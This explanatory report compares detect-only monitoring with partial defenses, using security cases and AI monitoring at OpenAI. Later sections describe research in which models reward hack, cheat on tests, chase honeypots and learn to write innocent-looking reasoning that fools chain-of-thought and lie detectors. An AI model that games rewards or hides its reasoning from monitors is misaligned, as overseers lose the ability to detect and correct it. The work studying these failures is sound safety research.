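# Detection without prevention as a deliberate strategy in AI safety engineering

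## What counts as detection without prevention

Detection without prevention means using an instrument that reports a failure but does nothing to stop it. For example, a household smoke alarm makes a noise when it senses smoke, but the fire keeps burning until somebody hears the alarm and acts. A sprinkler, by contrast, puts water on the flames even in an empty building. It does not put out every fire, because one that starts inside a wall may spread a long way before any water reaches it.

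This report is about when an engineer does better to deliberately choose detection without prevention. The choice is like installing a fire alarm instead of a sprinkler, though most people who could have only one would take the sprinkler. The question has become practical for AI companies, which now monitor systems whose behavior they cannot fully predict.

A *detector* is an instrument that reports a suspected failure. The report may be a false alarm, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm. A *partial defense* is a measure that stops some failures before they do harm, as a sprinkler does with fires. *Response* is whatever people or systems do after an alarm to limit the harm or prevent a repeat, from calling the fire brigade to rewiring the kitchen a month later. A detector is *detection-only* when it does not itself stop the failure it reports, though people may still stop it. A smoke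 alarm is therefore detection-only even when the fire brigade responds to it and saves the house.

### Preventive and detective controls

Auditors and computer security staff distinguished detection from prevention long before anyone applied the distinction to AI. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government, sets rules for how agencies guard against error and fraud. Its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, last revised in 2025, distinguishes the two mainly by timing. A preventive control acts before an unintended event, and a detective control discovers the event afterwards so that someone can correct it. A detective control's effectiveness therefore depends on how promptly the correction follows. GAO also tells managers to consider preventive controls first because these generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources, so anyone who deliberately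 chooses a detective control is going against standard advice and needs to give a reason.

In computer security, the usual pair is the firewall and the intrusion detection system. A firewall filters traffic at the edge of a network and blocks what its rules forbid. An intrusion detection system monitors activity inside the network and gives a warning when something looks suspicious. *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) classes the firewall as preventive and the intrusion detection system as detective. In the paper's account, an analyst responds to a warning by reading the logs to find out whether there was an attack, what type it was and how far it went. If the analyst confirms an attack, the firm limits further damage and recovers what it can from the damage already done.

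Intrusion detection grew out of billing records. Computers already kept audit trails, which logged who had used which files and when. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) proposed reworking these logs for security officers by establishing the normal range of each user's activity and reporting whatever fell outside it. A thief with a stolen password passes every access check, but the theft may still show up as extra use at odd hours. Dorothy Denning's "An Intrusion-Detection Model" (1987) generalized the idea into a scheme of statistical profiles and rules that did not depend on any one make of computer.

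Products later combined detection and prevention. According to Scarfone and Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, an intrusion prevention system differs from an intrusion detection system only in that it can try to stop the threat it has found, for instance by cutting the connection. Administrators can usually switch that feature off, which leaves a detection system. The same product can therefore count as either, depending on how it is configured.

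### Some terms from AI

A *language model* is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. An *AI agent* is a language model with tools that let it carry out a task in many steps, such as running code, browsing the web or changing files. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses reinforcement learning to train models that reason before they answer. Such a model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, and a monitor can read it.

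*Misalignment* occurs when a model pursues something its developers or users did not intend. One form is *reward hacking*, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines as finding ways to receive high rewards in training without achieving the intended outcome. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the tests so that its broken program passes them.

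### Sorting the hard cases

An instrument is detection-only if it does not itself stop the failure it reports before harm is done. This is easy to judge for alarms and sprinklers, but harder for much of what AI companies run.

A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, might screen each request to a language model, refuse those that look like requests for malware, and log every refusal. It is a partial defense despite the logging. The log is useful even when the block works because, as Scarfone and Mell point out, an attacker who fails may try a different attack on the same weakness, and the system might not recognize it.

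A monitor that pages someone counts as detection without prevention, even when the person has orders to act. In August 2026 OpenAI described such a monitor for the training and testing of its more capable models. Detectors continuously inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to slower, more expensive automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. Because the system leaves the pause to people, the model can keep running for up to 30 minutes after the page. An earlier OpenAI monitor is an even clearer case, because it ran too late to interrupt anything. IT Brief Australia reported that it reviewed the sessions of the company's internal coding agents after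 they had ended and sent suspicious ones to human reviewers.

Automatic rollback is harder to classify because whether it counts as prevention depends on how one defines the failure. Suppose a shop installs a new version of its payment software, a monitor counts failed payments, and when the count passes a threshold the system restores the old version with no human involved. The monitor is detection-only for the failed payments it counted, since it stopped none of them, and the rollback is an automated response that protects later customers. But if the failure is "a bad version reaches every customer", the monitor and the rollback together do stop it, and they make up a partial defense. Canary releases, which give a new version to a small share of users first, depend on this arrangement.

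A monitor that pauses a session may prevent some actions and only detect others. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, comes with a system that checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that "automatically stop potentially unauthorized activity", which suggests prevention. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, specifies that the checks run asynchronously. The agent does not wait for them, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the session does not undo it. If an agent deletes a database and the monitor then halts the session, the monitor was detection-only for the deletion and a partial defense against whatever the agent would have done next.

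Whether the system can block a conversation also depends on how the developer connects to the model. Some connections preserve the conversation in a form that lets the system recognize its continuation and block it. On others, the system can send alerts but does not stop anything automatically, and OpenAI excludes one of its interfaces from this monitoring. An alert that marks a request as paused confirms only that the system registered a block, so the developer still has to check whether the agent stopped. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users to compare the findings with what they had asked for and, where the product offers the option, to let the agent continue if its actions were safe.

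### Sensitivity, false alarms and base rates

Three numbers describe how well a detector works. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless events that it flags. The *base rate* is the share of all monitored events that are real failures, and it doesn't depend on the detector. As an invented example, suppose a company monitors 100,000 agent sessions, of which 100 contain a real failure, with a detector that has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

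| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The detector catches nine failures in ten, and yet only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are real, about one in twelve. Harmless sessions are so much more common that 1% of them swamps 90% of the failures. With sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of alarms that are real is

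*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If failures were ten times as common, the same detector would raise 900 true alarms and 990 false ones, so nearly half its alarms would be true. Cavusoglu and colleagues use the same formula to calculate the probability that an alarm indicates an intrusion. Their base rate is the share of users who are dishonest multiplied by the probability that a dishonest user attacks.

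Security staff call the 999 false alarms "false positives" and the 10 missed attacks "false negatives". No setting removes both, and Scarfone and Mell note that reducing one usually increases the other. Many organizations choose to miss fewer attacks and pay analysts to sift through the extra false alarms.

### How a detector can reduce harm

A detector that stops nothing can still reduce harm in four ways. The most direct is by enabling a response. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company's layered monitoring is meant to let responders intervene before incidents escalate.

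*Deterrence* occurs when an actor misbehaves less because it expects to be caught and to suffer for it. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, an early US government manual, lists both detecting and deterring break-ins as uses of audit trails.

Estimation uses a detector's flags to work out how often failures happen. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. This comparison didn't require blocking any of the flagged behavior.

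Learning means finding out why a failure happened and fixing the cause. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a detector loaded with a copy of the firewall's rules. When it detects traffic that the firewall should have blocked, administrators know the firewall is misconfigured.

### By design or for want of a defense

Many detectors only detect because no better option was available. In *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection*, Lunt (1988) attributed the interest in auditing to the infeasibility of closing every security loophole and the lack of any technology that could keep legitimate users from abusing their authority, which left auditing as the last line of defense. GAO also allows for what it calls rare situations in which managers conclude that a preventive control would work better but cannot put one in place. They are then to strengthen and speed up detection.

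Such cases show that a detector can be better than nothing, but not that it is better than a partial defense, because nobody turned one down. Showing that requires cases in which the operator could have blocked but chose not to, such as one of OpenAI's tests of Astra. The company set very hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment and planted honeypots, decoy targets that a model would go after only if it were trying to cheat. As OpenAI describes the test, the safeguards ran in observation-only mode so that the testers could see what each model would do. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

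Some detectors could not block failures even if their operators wanted them to. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that finds unknown failures from the way users respond to a model, and users respond only after the model has failed. OpenAI's misalignment monitor also seems unable to block conversations on its alert-only connections. It can block a conversation when it can recognize the continuation, but it apparently cannot recognize continuations on those connections.

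## When a detector saves more than a partial defense

A partial defense reduces losses from its first day because it prevents some failures. A detector usually saves less at first, but it can overtake the defense later if people use its reports to remove the causes of the failures. Simple arithmetic shows how effective those repairs have to be.

Cavusoglu and colleagues model a firm that pays a fixed sum each time it checks a user's logs, has some probability of finding a real intrusion, and recovers a fraction of the damage if it finds one. A check is worthwhile when the expected recovery is greater than its cost. The model covers a single encounter between a firm and a hacker, so it leaves out repairs that would protect the firm next time, which can matter more over a year than the recovery.

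### A worked comparison

Suppose a company's AI agents carry out 10,000 tasks a month, of which 10 fail and cause a loss. The company can afford either a partial defense or a detector. The example uses these invented figures:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | failures a month | 10 |
| *h* | harmless tasks a month | 9,990 |
| *L* | loss from each failure | 100 |
| *k* | share of failures the defense stops | 40% |
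| *w* | share of harmless tasks the defense wrongly blocks | 0.5% |
| *c* | cost of each wrong block | 2 |
| *s* | sensitivity of the detector | 80% |
| *r* | share of each caught loss that response recovers | 20% |
| *m* | monthly cost of reviewing alarms | 60 |
| *t* | months before engineers fix the cause | 3 |
| *g* | share of failures the fix removes | 70% |

With neither instrument, the company loses *nL*, which is 1,000 a month or 12,000 a year. With the partial defense, it loses about

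*n*(1 − *k*)*L* + *hwc* = 600 + 100 = 700 a month.

The six failures that get through account for 600 of the loss, and wrongly blocking about 50 harmless tasks accounts for 100. Over a year the loss is about 8,400.

The detector flags eight of the ten failures, and response recovers 20 from each. The monthly loss is

*nL*(1 − *sr*) + *m* = 840 + 60 = 900.

That makes 10,800 a year, which is better than doing nothing but 2,400 worse than the defense.

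Now suppose engineers read the reports, find a common cause and fix it after three months. The fix removes 70% of the failures, so the monthly loss drops to 252 plus the 60 for review, or 312. Three months at 900 and nine at 312 add up to 5,508, well below the defense's 8,400. The general formula for the detector's first year is

12*m* + *nL*(1 − *sr*)[12 − (12 − *t*)*g*].

Setting this equal to 8,400 gives a break-even *g* of about 32%, so a fix after three months that removed a third of the failures would be just enough to justify the detector.

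For the first three months, the company loses 200 a month more with the detector than it would with the defense. From the fourth month it loses 388 a month less, so it recovers the extra 600 in under two months. If the fix took longer than about eight months, the company would not recover the extra loss within the year. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the fix itself. If that were more than 2,892, the company would lose less in the first year with the defense.

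The comparison also assumes that only the detector leads to a fix, but a defense can keep a log too. If engineers used the defense's log to make the same fix after three months, the company would lose only 4,620 over the year, less than with the detector. If they took about two months longer, the losses would be roughly equal. The detector therefore saves more only if engineers learn something from it that they would not learn from the defense, or would learn much later. This is plausible in the example, since the defense recognizes four failures in ten and lets the other six through without flagging them, while the detector flags eight. But an engineer choosing between real instruments would have to check whether it holds.

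### Failures that happen only once

Suppose instead that the company faces one irreversible failure in the year, costing 12,000, the same total as before. The defense still has a 40% chance of stopping it, so the expected loss is 7,200 plus 1,200 for wrong blocks, or 8,400. The detector leaves the full 12,000 loss and adds 720 for review, for a total of 12,720, which is more than the company would lose with neither.

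The detector lost its advantage because responding to the failure could not recover anything, and the fix had no later failures to prevent. For detection without prevention to work, failures must repeat, and the system must run long enough after the fix for the avoided losses to add up. Arguments that visible AI incidents can be useful depend on the same conditions.

For a detector to save more, someone must also be able to fix the causes of the failures it finds. If ten agents fail each month because of one badly written instruction, engineers can rewrite it. If the ten failures have ten unrelated causes, each repair prevents only about 10% of failures, well short of the 32% needed to break even. If the cause is an outsider's wish to steal something, the company may be able to block one route of attack but cannot remove the cause.

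Finally, the company has to be able to bear each loss while it learns. Expected loss treats 120 losses of 100 as equal to a single loss of 12,000. A company with 5,000 in the bank could survive the small losses if they came gradually and its income covered them, but the large one would bankrupt it. Expected loss also doesn't show who pays, and a company might willingly accept losses that fall mostly on its customers.

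### Why not let the detector block?

The detector in the example recognizes twice as many failures as the defense stops, so the company could set it to block whatever it flags. This is a strong objection to using it only for detection. Suppose its false-alarm rate is 1%. Each month it would stop eight failures and wrongly block about 100 harmless tasks. The two missed failures would cost 200, the wrong blocks another 200 and review 60, for a total of 460 a month or 5,520 a year. Without any fix, the company would lose almost exactly what it lost with detection alone and a good fix. With the same fix after three months, the yearly total would be 4,260.

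Given those figures, the company should let the detector block. Anyone who wants to keep it detection-only has to show that blocking would cost more than this or interfere with the fix.

False blocks are the easiest cost to quantify. Blocking a real failure saves 80 beyond what response would have recovered, so blocking eight a month saves 640. If the system also makes 100 wrong blocks a month, blocking is worth it only when each wrong block costs less than 6.40. If a wrong block costs 2, because someone has to click a button and restart the task, blocking is worth it. If it costs 50, because it interrupts a job that had been running all day, the company loses 5,000 a month to save 640. *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) reports that many commercial intrusion detection systems did not support automatic action against suspected intrusions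 because they raised too many false alarms. This is a good reason not to block automatically when harmless events vastly outnumber failures and interruptions are expensive, but it becomes weaker as detectors improve.

The other common reasons are that blocking stops further evidence from being collected, that it shows an adversary what the detector recognizes, and that checking everything in advance takes time and computing power. A well-documented break-in from the 1980s tests all of these reasons.

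### Watching an intruder at Berkeley

In August 1986 the accounting program at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a research institute in California, could not balance its books because someone had added an account without a billing address. The staff deleted the account, then noticed somebody with a system manager's powers trying to change the accounting records. As the astronomer Clifford Stoll (1988) recounts in *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, they left the intruder's access open while they recorded what he did and tried to trace him, rather than closing the security hole and changing the passwords.

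They attached printers and recorders to the incoming lines, outside the computers, where even an intruder with a system manager's powers could not see them. When someone used a stolen account, an alarm paged the operator but did not block the session. The operator watched the session and could disconnect the intruder at once if he began to delete files or damage a system. If the intruder seemed to be entering a sensitive computer or downloading sensitive files, the operator could put noise on the line that looked like ordinary network trouble.

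The trace led first to a defense contractor in Virginia, whose network let the intruder dial out to computers around the country. After LBL warned it, the contractor tightened access to its modems, and the intruder came back to LBL by other routes, which pointed to Germany. His connections were too short for telephone technicians to find the exact line, so LBL's staff wrote fake files about research for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defense program, and left them where he would look. He spent more than an hour reading them, and the technicians completed the trace during that time.

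Over ten months, the staff watched the intruder attack about 450 computers and get into more than 30. Stoll puts the intruder's legal liability for computing time, network time and tracking at over $100,000. The intruder tried not to destroy anything, but he unknowingly caused a physics experiment to lose data. Before LBL detected him, he had also entered a computer that controlled a medical experiment in real time, and Stoll believes a patient might have been severely injured. Watching him did not cause that risk, but an intruder under observation could have created a similar one before the operator reacted.

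By leaving the intruder's access open, LBL was able to trace him, and by the time Stoll published, the police had caught some suspects. The staff also had a nearly complete record of his methods, including a bug in a popular text editor that he had used to gain a system manager's powers. The record also served as a rough survey of network security. The intruder tried obvious account names and trivial passwords on about 220 computers that were available when he called, and got into about 5% of them. LBL usually told the managers of the computers he attacked, and most shut him out immediately. Once the trace was over, LBL made passwords expire, eliminated shared accounts and hired a student to look for more holes.

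Stoll argues that locking the intruder out would have achieved little. LBL had hundreds of networked computers, and the staff could not have been sure of changing every password or finding everything he had hidden. The intruder once returned after almost a year and used programs he had hidden earlier to regain a system manager's powers, even though someone had since patched the original hole. He also had other ways into the military network he wanted to reach. A lockout would have been only a partial defense, and perhaps a poor one for the rest of the network.

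LBL did no classified research, so its own losses were bearable. Its choice to let the intruder stay is harder to defend on behalf of the other sites he attacked. Stoll asks whether LBL became a party to those attacks by staying open. Nobody can say how many of the 30 or so break-ins a lockout would have prevented. Stoll is also judging a chase that he ran and that succeeded. A laboratory might not have published an article if a patient had died while it was watching an intruder.

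### Evidence, secrecy and delay

The LBL case supports the argument about evidence. The technicians needed an hour to complete a trace, and blocking the intruder at the first alarm would have ended each session within moments. LBL most wanted to identify him, and it could do so only if he carried on. Many failures are simpler. If a coding agent tries to delete the wrong folder, a log of the blocked command and the steps before it may give engineers all the information they need. Even when they do learn more by watching, they learn less from each repetition. Once LBL had its trace, it had little reason to stay open and began to tighten its systems.

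The argument about secrecy applies to adversaries who can adapt. The intruder at LBL read the staff's electronic mail for signs that they had noticed him, and he disconnected quickly if he saw a system manager logged on. The staff discussed him by telephone and planted false messages to reassure him. An obvious block would have undone this work. However, other sites blocked him constantly and he kept attacking computers. The lockout in Virginia only changed his route. So a block at LBL would probably have stopped the staff from watching him without making him more careful or driving him off. The argument is weak for accidental failures because a program with a bug does not adapt to the blocks it meets, although a model in training may do so without anyone intending it.

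Delay is a reason to block selectively, because a system must check an action before it happens in order to block it. If a check takes two seconds and an agent takes 200 steps, the agent finishes nearly seven minutes later. OpenAI's misalignment monitor avoids this delay by running alongside the agent, but it sometimes flags an action that is already complete. If most of the steps are harmless file reads, a company could make the agent wait only before it deletes data or sends money. Those few seconds would be minor compared with the loss they might prevent.

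Stoll also warns that monitors inside an operating system use computing resources, may slow other work, and need such high privileges that they may introduce new security holes. LBL avoided these problems by keeping its equipment outside the computers, and the operator could still intervene by cutting the line.

Of the four reasons for not letting a detector block actions, the risk of false blocks can justify the choice for as long as most alarms are wrong and interruptions do a lot of harm. The need for evidence can justify it for a while, and secrecy can justify it when there is an adversary to fool. The delay that blocking adds seldom justifies it when the dangerous actions are few and easy to identify.

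### Report-only modes

Two widely used internet security standards have a report-only mode, in which a rule logs what it would have blocked but lets it pass. Users can then find false blocks before they turn on enforcement.

A website can send the browser a *Content Security Policy* (CSP), which lists the sources from which its pages may load scripts and other content. The browser blocks everything else, which limits the damage if an attacker inserts a malicious script into a page. It also blocks any legitimate script whose source the site's owner forgot to list. In report-only mode, the browser loads everything and reports what the policy would have blocked.

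Many site owners never moved from reporting violations to blocking them. In *Complex Security Policy?*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to track the Content Security Policies (CSPs) of 10,000 highly ranked websites. Of the 449 sites that tested content restrictions in report-only mode, 251, or 56%, never enforced any policy. *Deployed CSP Analysis*, which collects the paper's main findings, lists CSP's complexity as the suspected reason. The archived policies date from 2012 to 2018, according to *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026), a study of a newer browser defense.

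More recent surveys count sites at a single moment, so they cannot show how many switched from report-only policies to enforcement, but they do show that report-only policies are now a small minority. In July 2022, a crawl for *The Nonce-nce of Web Security* (2023) found 10,034 sites with a CSP, of which 10.8% only reported violations. In *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, Helme (2026) got responses from 819,002 sites and found 170,057 enforced policies and 9,979 report-only ones, about one for every 17 enforced.

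Enforcement does not guarantee much protection, though. Helme, who runs a company that collects such reports for website owners, found that nearly half of the enforced policies contained a keyword that allows scripts written directly into the page, the kind an attacker is likely to inject. The HTTP Archive, which surveys millions of websites, found the keyword on 92% of the sites whose policies set rules for scripts, although browsers ignore it in some configurations. Some owners may have loosened their policies to stop the false blocks and lost much of the protection as a result. Only 4.8% of the enforced policies in Helme's survey had reporting turned on, so most of these owners would not learn what browsers blocked.

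The other standard, *DMARC*, deals with forged email. The owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a policy for messages with that domain in the sender's address that fail an authentication check. The owner can ask receiving mail servers to do nothing, to quarantine the message (usually in the spam folder) or to reject it, and can also give an address for the servers' reports. DMARC's report-only mode is a policy of doing nothing, with a reporting address.

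About half the domains that use DMARC have a policy of taking no action on messages that fail its checks. Helme found this policy in 51.4% of 398,597 records. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, found 458,467 domains with a DMARC record in July 2026, of which 46.9% had a policy of quarantining or rejecting all failing messages. That share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days.

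*From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current measure of how many domains move from reporting to enforcement. It draws on daily checks of the DMARC records of 100,000 popular domains from April to December 2025. At the start, 19,625 domains were in report-only mode. Eight months later, about 11% of them had moved to enforcement while still receiving reports, with 1,257 quarantining and 968 rejecting all failing messages. At that pace, half of the original group would still be only reporting after nearly four years.

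A few domains weakened their DMARC protection during the study. Seventy-three went from full rejection to report-only mode, and 185 began quarantining messages and then appeared to drop DMARC altogether. Länge and colleagues think the second group probably did so because of too many false positives. Some of those domains may only have been temporarily unreachable, since the study counted unreachable domains as having no DMARC.

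Many domain owners who ask for no action are not detecting anything either. In the April 2025 data, 15.5% of valid records neither protected recipients nor gave a reporting address. The most common record in Berezin's data, which 58,064 domains published word for word, also does neither. Large email providers are partly responsible. Google and Yahoo began requiring a DMARC record from high-volume senders in 2024, and Microsoft followed in 2025, but a record that asks for no action is enough to comply. These owners published the minimum needed to get their mail delivered, without weighing a detector against a defense.

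For owners who do receive reports, DMARC differs from the worked example because they cannot fix the cause of forged email, which somebody else sends. Länge and colleagues suggest that an owner who sees a phishing campaign can warn customers, but they expect this to have only a limited effect. The owner can fix its own legitimate mail that fails the check, perhaps because an outside company sends its newsletters from a server the owner forgot to register. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, points out that owners without reports have less evidence for finding such forgotten senders and moving safely to enforcement. So the reports mainly reduce the harm a later block would do, by lowering *w* in the example, and they do little good if the owner never starts blocking.

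Part of the reason a domain never moves from report-only mode to blocking may be that different people lose money from each kind of mistake. The owner loses money if the domain rejects its own invoices, while forged invoices that get through take money from the people who pay them. An owner who counts only its own losses will stay in report-only mode longer than one who counts everybody's, much as LBL could stay open to an intruder who was mostly attacking other people's computers. Setting an end date, and deciding beforehand how many false blocks would justify an extension, would at least force the owner to reconsider.

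### Blocking some of the time

An operator can block only the clearest cases a detector flags and have it report the rest without blocking them. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu assume that a detector's sensitivity equals its false-alarm rate raised to some fixed power between 0 and 1, a curve they derive from a possible distribution of suspicion scores. If the detector in the worked example follows that curve, tightening its threshold until the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1% reduces its sensitivity only from 80% to about 72%. It would then block about seven failures and ten harmless tasks a month. Even if each wrong block cost 50, the company would save about 570 and lose 500.

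In the same paper, a firewall should let more traffic through if it has a detector behind it. But a firm that configures the two badly may do worse with both than with either alone, even when each would have been worth having by itself.

Another compromise is to block a random 95% of the tasks that the detector flags and let the other 5% continue under observation. With eight real failures flagged each month, about five a year would run to the end, at an extra cost of 32 a month. Engineers would see how these failures develop and learn how many of the flagged tasks were harmless. If they found the 70% fix only because of this sample, the company would save about 140 a month. Even a 5% sample would be reckless for failures like the one that cost 12,000.

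Random sampling also works badly against an attacker who can try again. With a 5% sample, an attacker who sends 20 messages has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. DMARC used to offer a version of this compromise, a percentage setting that asked servers to apply a policy to only some of the failing messages. Länge and colleagues advise against it because an attacker can get around the stricter policy by sending more email. According to the email industry site emailexpert, most mail servers also applied the setting correctly only at 0% or 100%, and ignored the values in between or applied them unpredictably. The new DMARC standard deprecated the setting in May 2026 (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026).

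The same standard has a testing mode that weakens the block for every message. According to PowerDMARC's *DMARC RFC 9989, 9990, and 9991 Replace RFC 7489*, a domain owner can use this mode to ask servers to apply a policy one step milder than the published one. An owner who plans to reject forged mail can therefore have it quarantined first, so a legitimate message caught by mistake lands in the spam folder, where the recipient can still find it. Some servers do not support the new standard yet, so they will ignore the request and may reject the message anyway.

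## Why some detectors are kept out of a model's training

An AI company can use a detector's reports to retrain the system being watched. Suppose a monitor flags a coding agent for rewriting its own tests. The company could use the monitor as a *penalty*, lowering the agent's score for each flag during training so that the flagged behavior becomes less likely. It could use the monitor as an *acceptance test*, training the agent without it and releasing the agent only if it passes at the end. Or it could treat a flag as *diagnostic evidence* and have engineers find out why the agent rewrote the tests and fix the cause, which might be a badly designed grader.

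Penalizing an agent during training whenever a detector flags its behavior may remove that behavior. But it can also ruin the detector, because the agent may learn to avoid the flags and keep the behavior.

### How a penalty can teach concealment

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard programming task. An attempt scores 1 point if the program passes the tests and loses 1 point if the detector flags it. Twelve attempts are honest and fail, so they score 0. The other four pass the tests by cheating. The detector flags three of them, so they also score 0, but it misses the fourth, which scores 1. Training reinforces the missed cheat because it has the highest score.

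Over many rounds of training, missed cheats become a larger share of all cheats. The detector's sensitivity falls from 75% toward zero, although nobody has changed the detector. This happens even if the model has no intent to deceive and no knowledge of the detector, because cheats that escape detection score higher.

If one of the 16 attempts had solved the task honestly, it would also have scored 1, and training would have reinforced it. So a penalty can teach honesty or concealment, depending largely on which the model finds first and more often. Concealment is especially easy to find when the detector reads only the chain of thought, because the model can keep cheating in its actions and change only what it writes beforehand.

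### The OpenAI experiment and later work

In the best-known demonstration, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (OpenAI, March 2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by reward hacking. A monitor read the chain of thought and penalized reasoning that showed a plan to cheat. The model went on cheating, but its reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, as Cundy and Gleave (2025) recount in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

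Baker and colleagues deliberately kept the monitor in that experiment from seeing the model's tool calls and code edits, so that they could study pressure on the reasoning alone. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an online essay that collects arguments on both sides, reports Josh Levy's objection that this restriction made hiding the plan the easiest way to a high score. Levy argues that if the monitor had also seen the actions, honest work might have been easier than concealment. The experiment established that a penalty can teach concealment, but it doesn't show how likely that is with a better-informed monitor.

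Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found the same effect in a much smaller model and recorded how it developed. The model wrote short programs and earned rewards for passing two tests it could see. The researchers held back a third test to check whether each program worked in general. A monitor read the model's reasoning, and the model earned more when the monitor judged it honest. The model cheated less for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, so a developer who stopped there would have thought this extra reward was working. The model then learned to write reasoning that fooled the monitor and went back to cheating.

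In a later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the same way and picked out a version that cheated often and hid it well. It cheated on 86.3% of tasks, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheats. They chose this version because it was extreme, so the figures show how badly a detector can fail after such training, not how badly it usually does.

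Cundy and Gleave, who work at the research organization FAR.AI, found conditions in which a detector taught honesty instead. They trained a small language model to answer questions from a briefing, such as whether a company's app had recently had any problems. Their lie detector read the model's internal activity. A lie that the detector missed was worth 2, a truthful answer 1, and a lie that the detector caught −1. If a detector with sensitivity *s* caught lies at random, the average lie would earn

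2(1 − *s*) − *s* = 2 − 3*s*,

so lying would pay better than honesty only if *s* were below one third. Yet a model that they trained with a detector of 57% sensitivity lied in 93% of its answers. The formula fails because the model did not tell average lies. Nearly all of its lies scored just low enough to escape the detector.

With a detector of 95% sensitivity, only 8% of the answers were lies. The share of lies dropped abruptly at a sensitivity of about 70% to 75%. Penalizing the model for drifting from its original behavior, which was fairly honest, also helped. A model that learned from a fixed set of answers, without trying out its own, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic sensitivities, probably because it had little chance to discover which lies the detector missed. Cundy and Gleave are unsure how well this applies to the largest models. Those may need fewer examples to discover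 what a detector misses, and companies have been weakening the penalty for drift when they train models to reason.

### Concealment without a penalty

A detector can become less accurate even when it is kept out of the reward. In another of the 2026 experiments by Anwar and colleagues, a model answered hard mathematics questions, and the grader accepted any negative number as correct. Although nobody penalized the model's reasoning, the model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine, with correct intermediate steps, and then give an answer that exploited the grader. The monitor's accuracy fell sharply. The researchers had built the loophole and hinted at it in the model's instructions, so a model might take much longer to learn this behavior without such help.

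*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that training against a monitor can obfuscate a model's reasoning even when the monitor sees only the model's outputs. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalize and make its reasoning look safe too. And because the answer comes after the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, so that rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning. The researchers tried a remedy for each. According to their summary, *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT*, the remedies made the reasoning easier to monitor in two of three settings without making the model worse at its tasks.

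Other kinds of training can instead make reasoning more revealing. Anwar and colleagues added a reward that is high when a model's output is easier to predict from its own chain of thought than from the ones it wrote on other attempts at the same task. If *x* is the task, *o* the output, *z* the chain of thought that came before it, and *z*₁ to *z*ₙ all the chains of thought from that batch of attempts, the reward is proportional to

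log *P*(*o* | *x*, *z*) − log [average of *P*(*o* | *x*, *z*ₖ) over *k*].

A model that writes innocent reasoning before cheating gets a low reward, because the reasoning gives no clue to the cheat. The reward doesn't require labels for which attempts cheated. When trained with it, the programming model stopped cheating even though the researchers still rewarded it for satisfying the monitor, and the mathematics model never started cheating. In a third setting, a model that translated mathematical statements into a formal language cheated less but did not stop.

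A model could try to earn a reward for predictable answers by copying its answer into its reasoning. When a larger model was told that the grader gave this reward, 55% of its chains of thought contained the answer at least twice, compared with 4% normally. Explicit attempts to game the grader stayed at about 1%, and the copying barely raised the reward.

Anwar and colleagues partly repaired the version that had cheated on 86.3% of tasks by using the same idea with a limit on how far the model's behavior may shift. Its cheating rate fell to 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating that remained, which means it still missed most of it. In 1,000 tasks, the number of undetected cheats would fall from about 850 to about 170.

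### Testing a finished model

An acceptance test puts no pressure on a model while it trains, so misaligned models do not get better at passing. How much a pass is worth then follows from Bayes' rule, in the form that gave the share of real alarms earlier. If *a* is the share of candidate models that are aligned, *p* the share of aligned models that pass and *q* the share of misaligned models that pass, the share of passing models that are aligned is

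*ap* / (*ap* + *q*(1 − *a*)).

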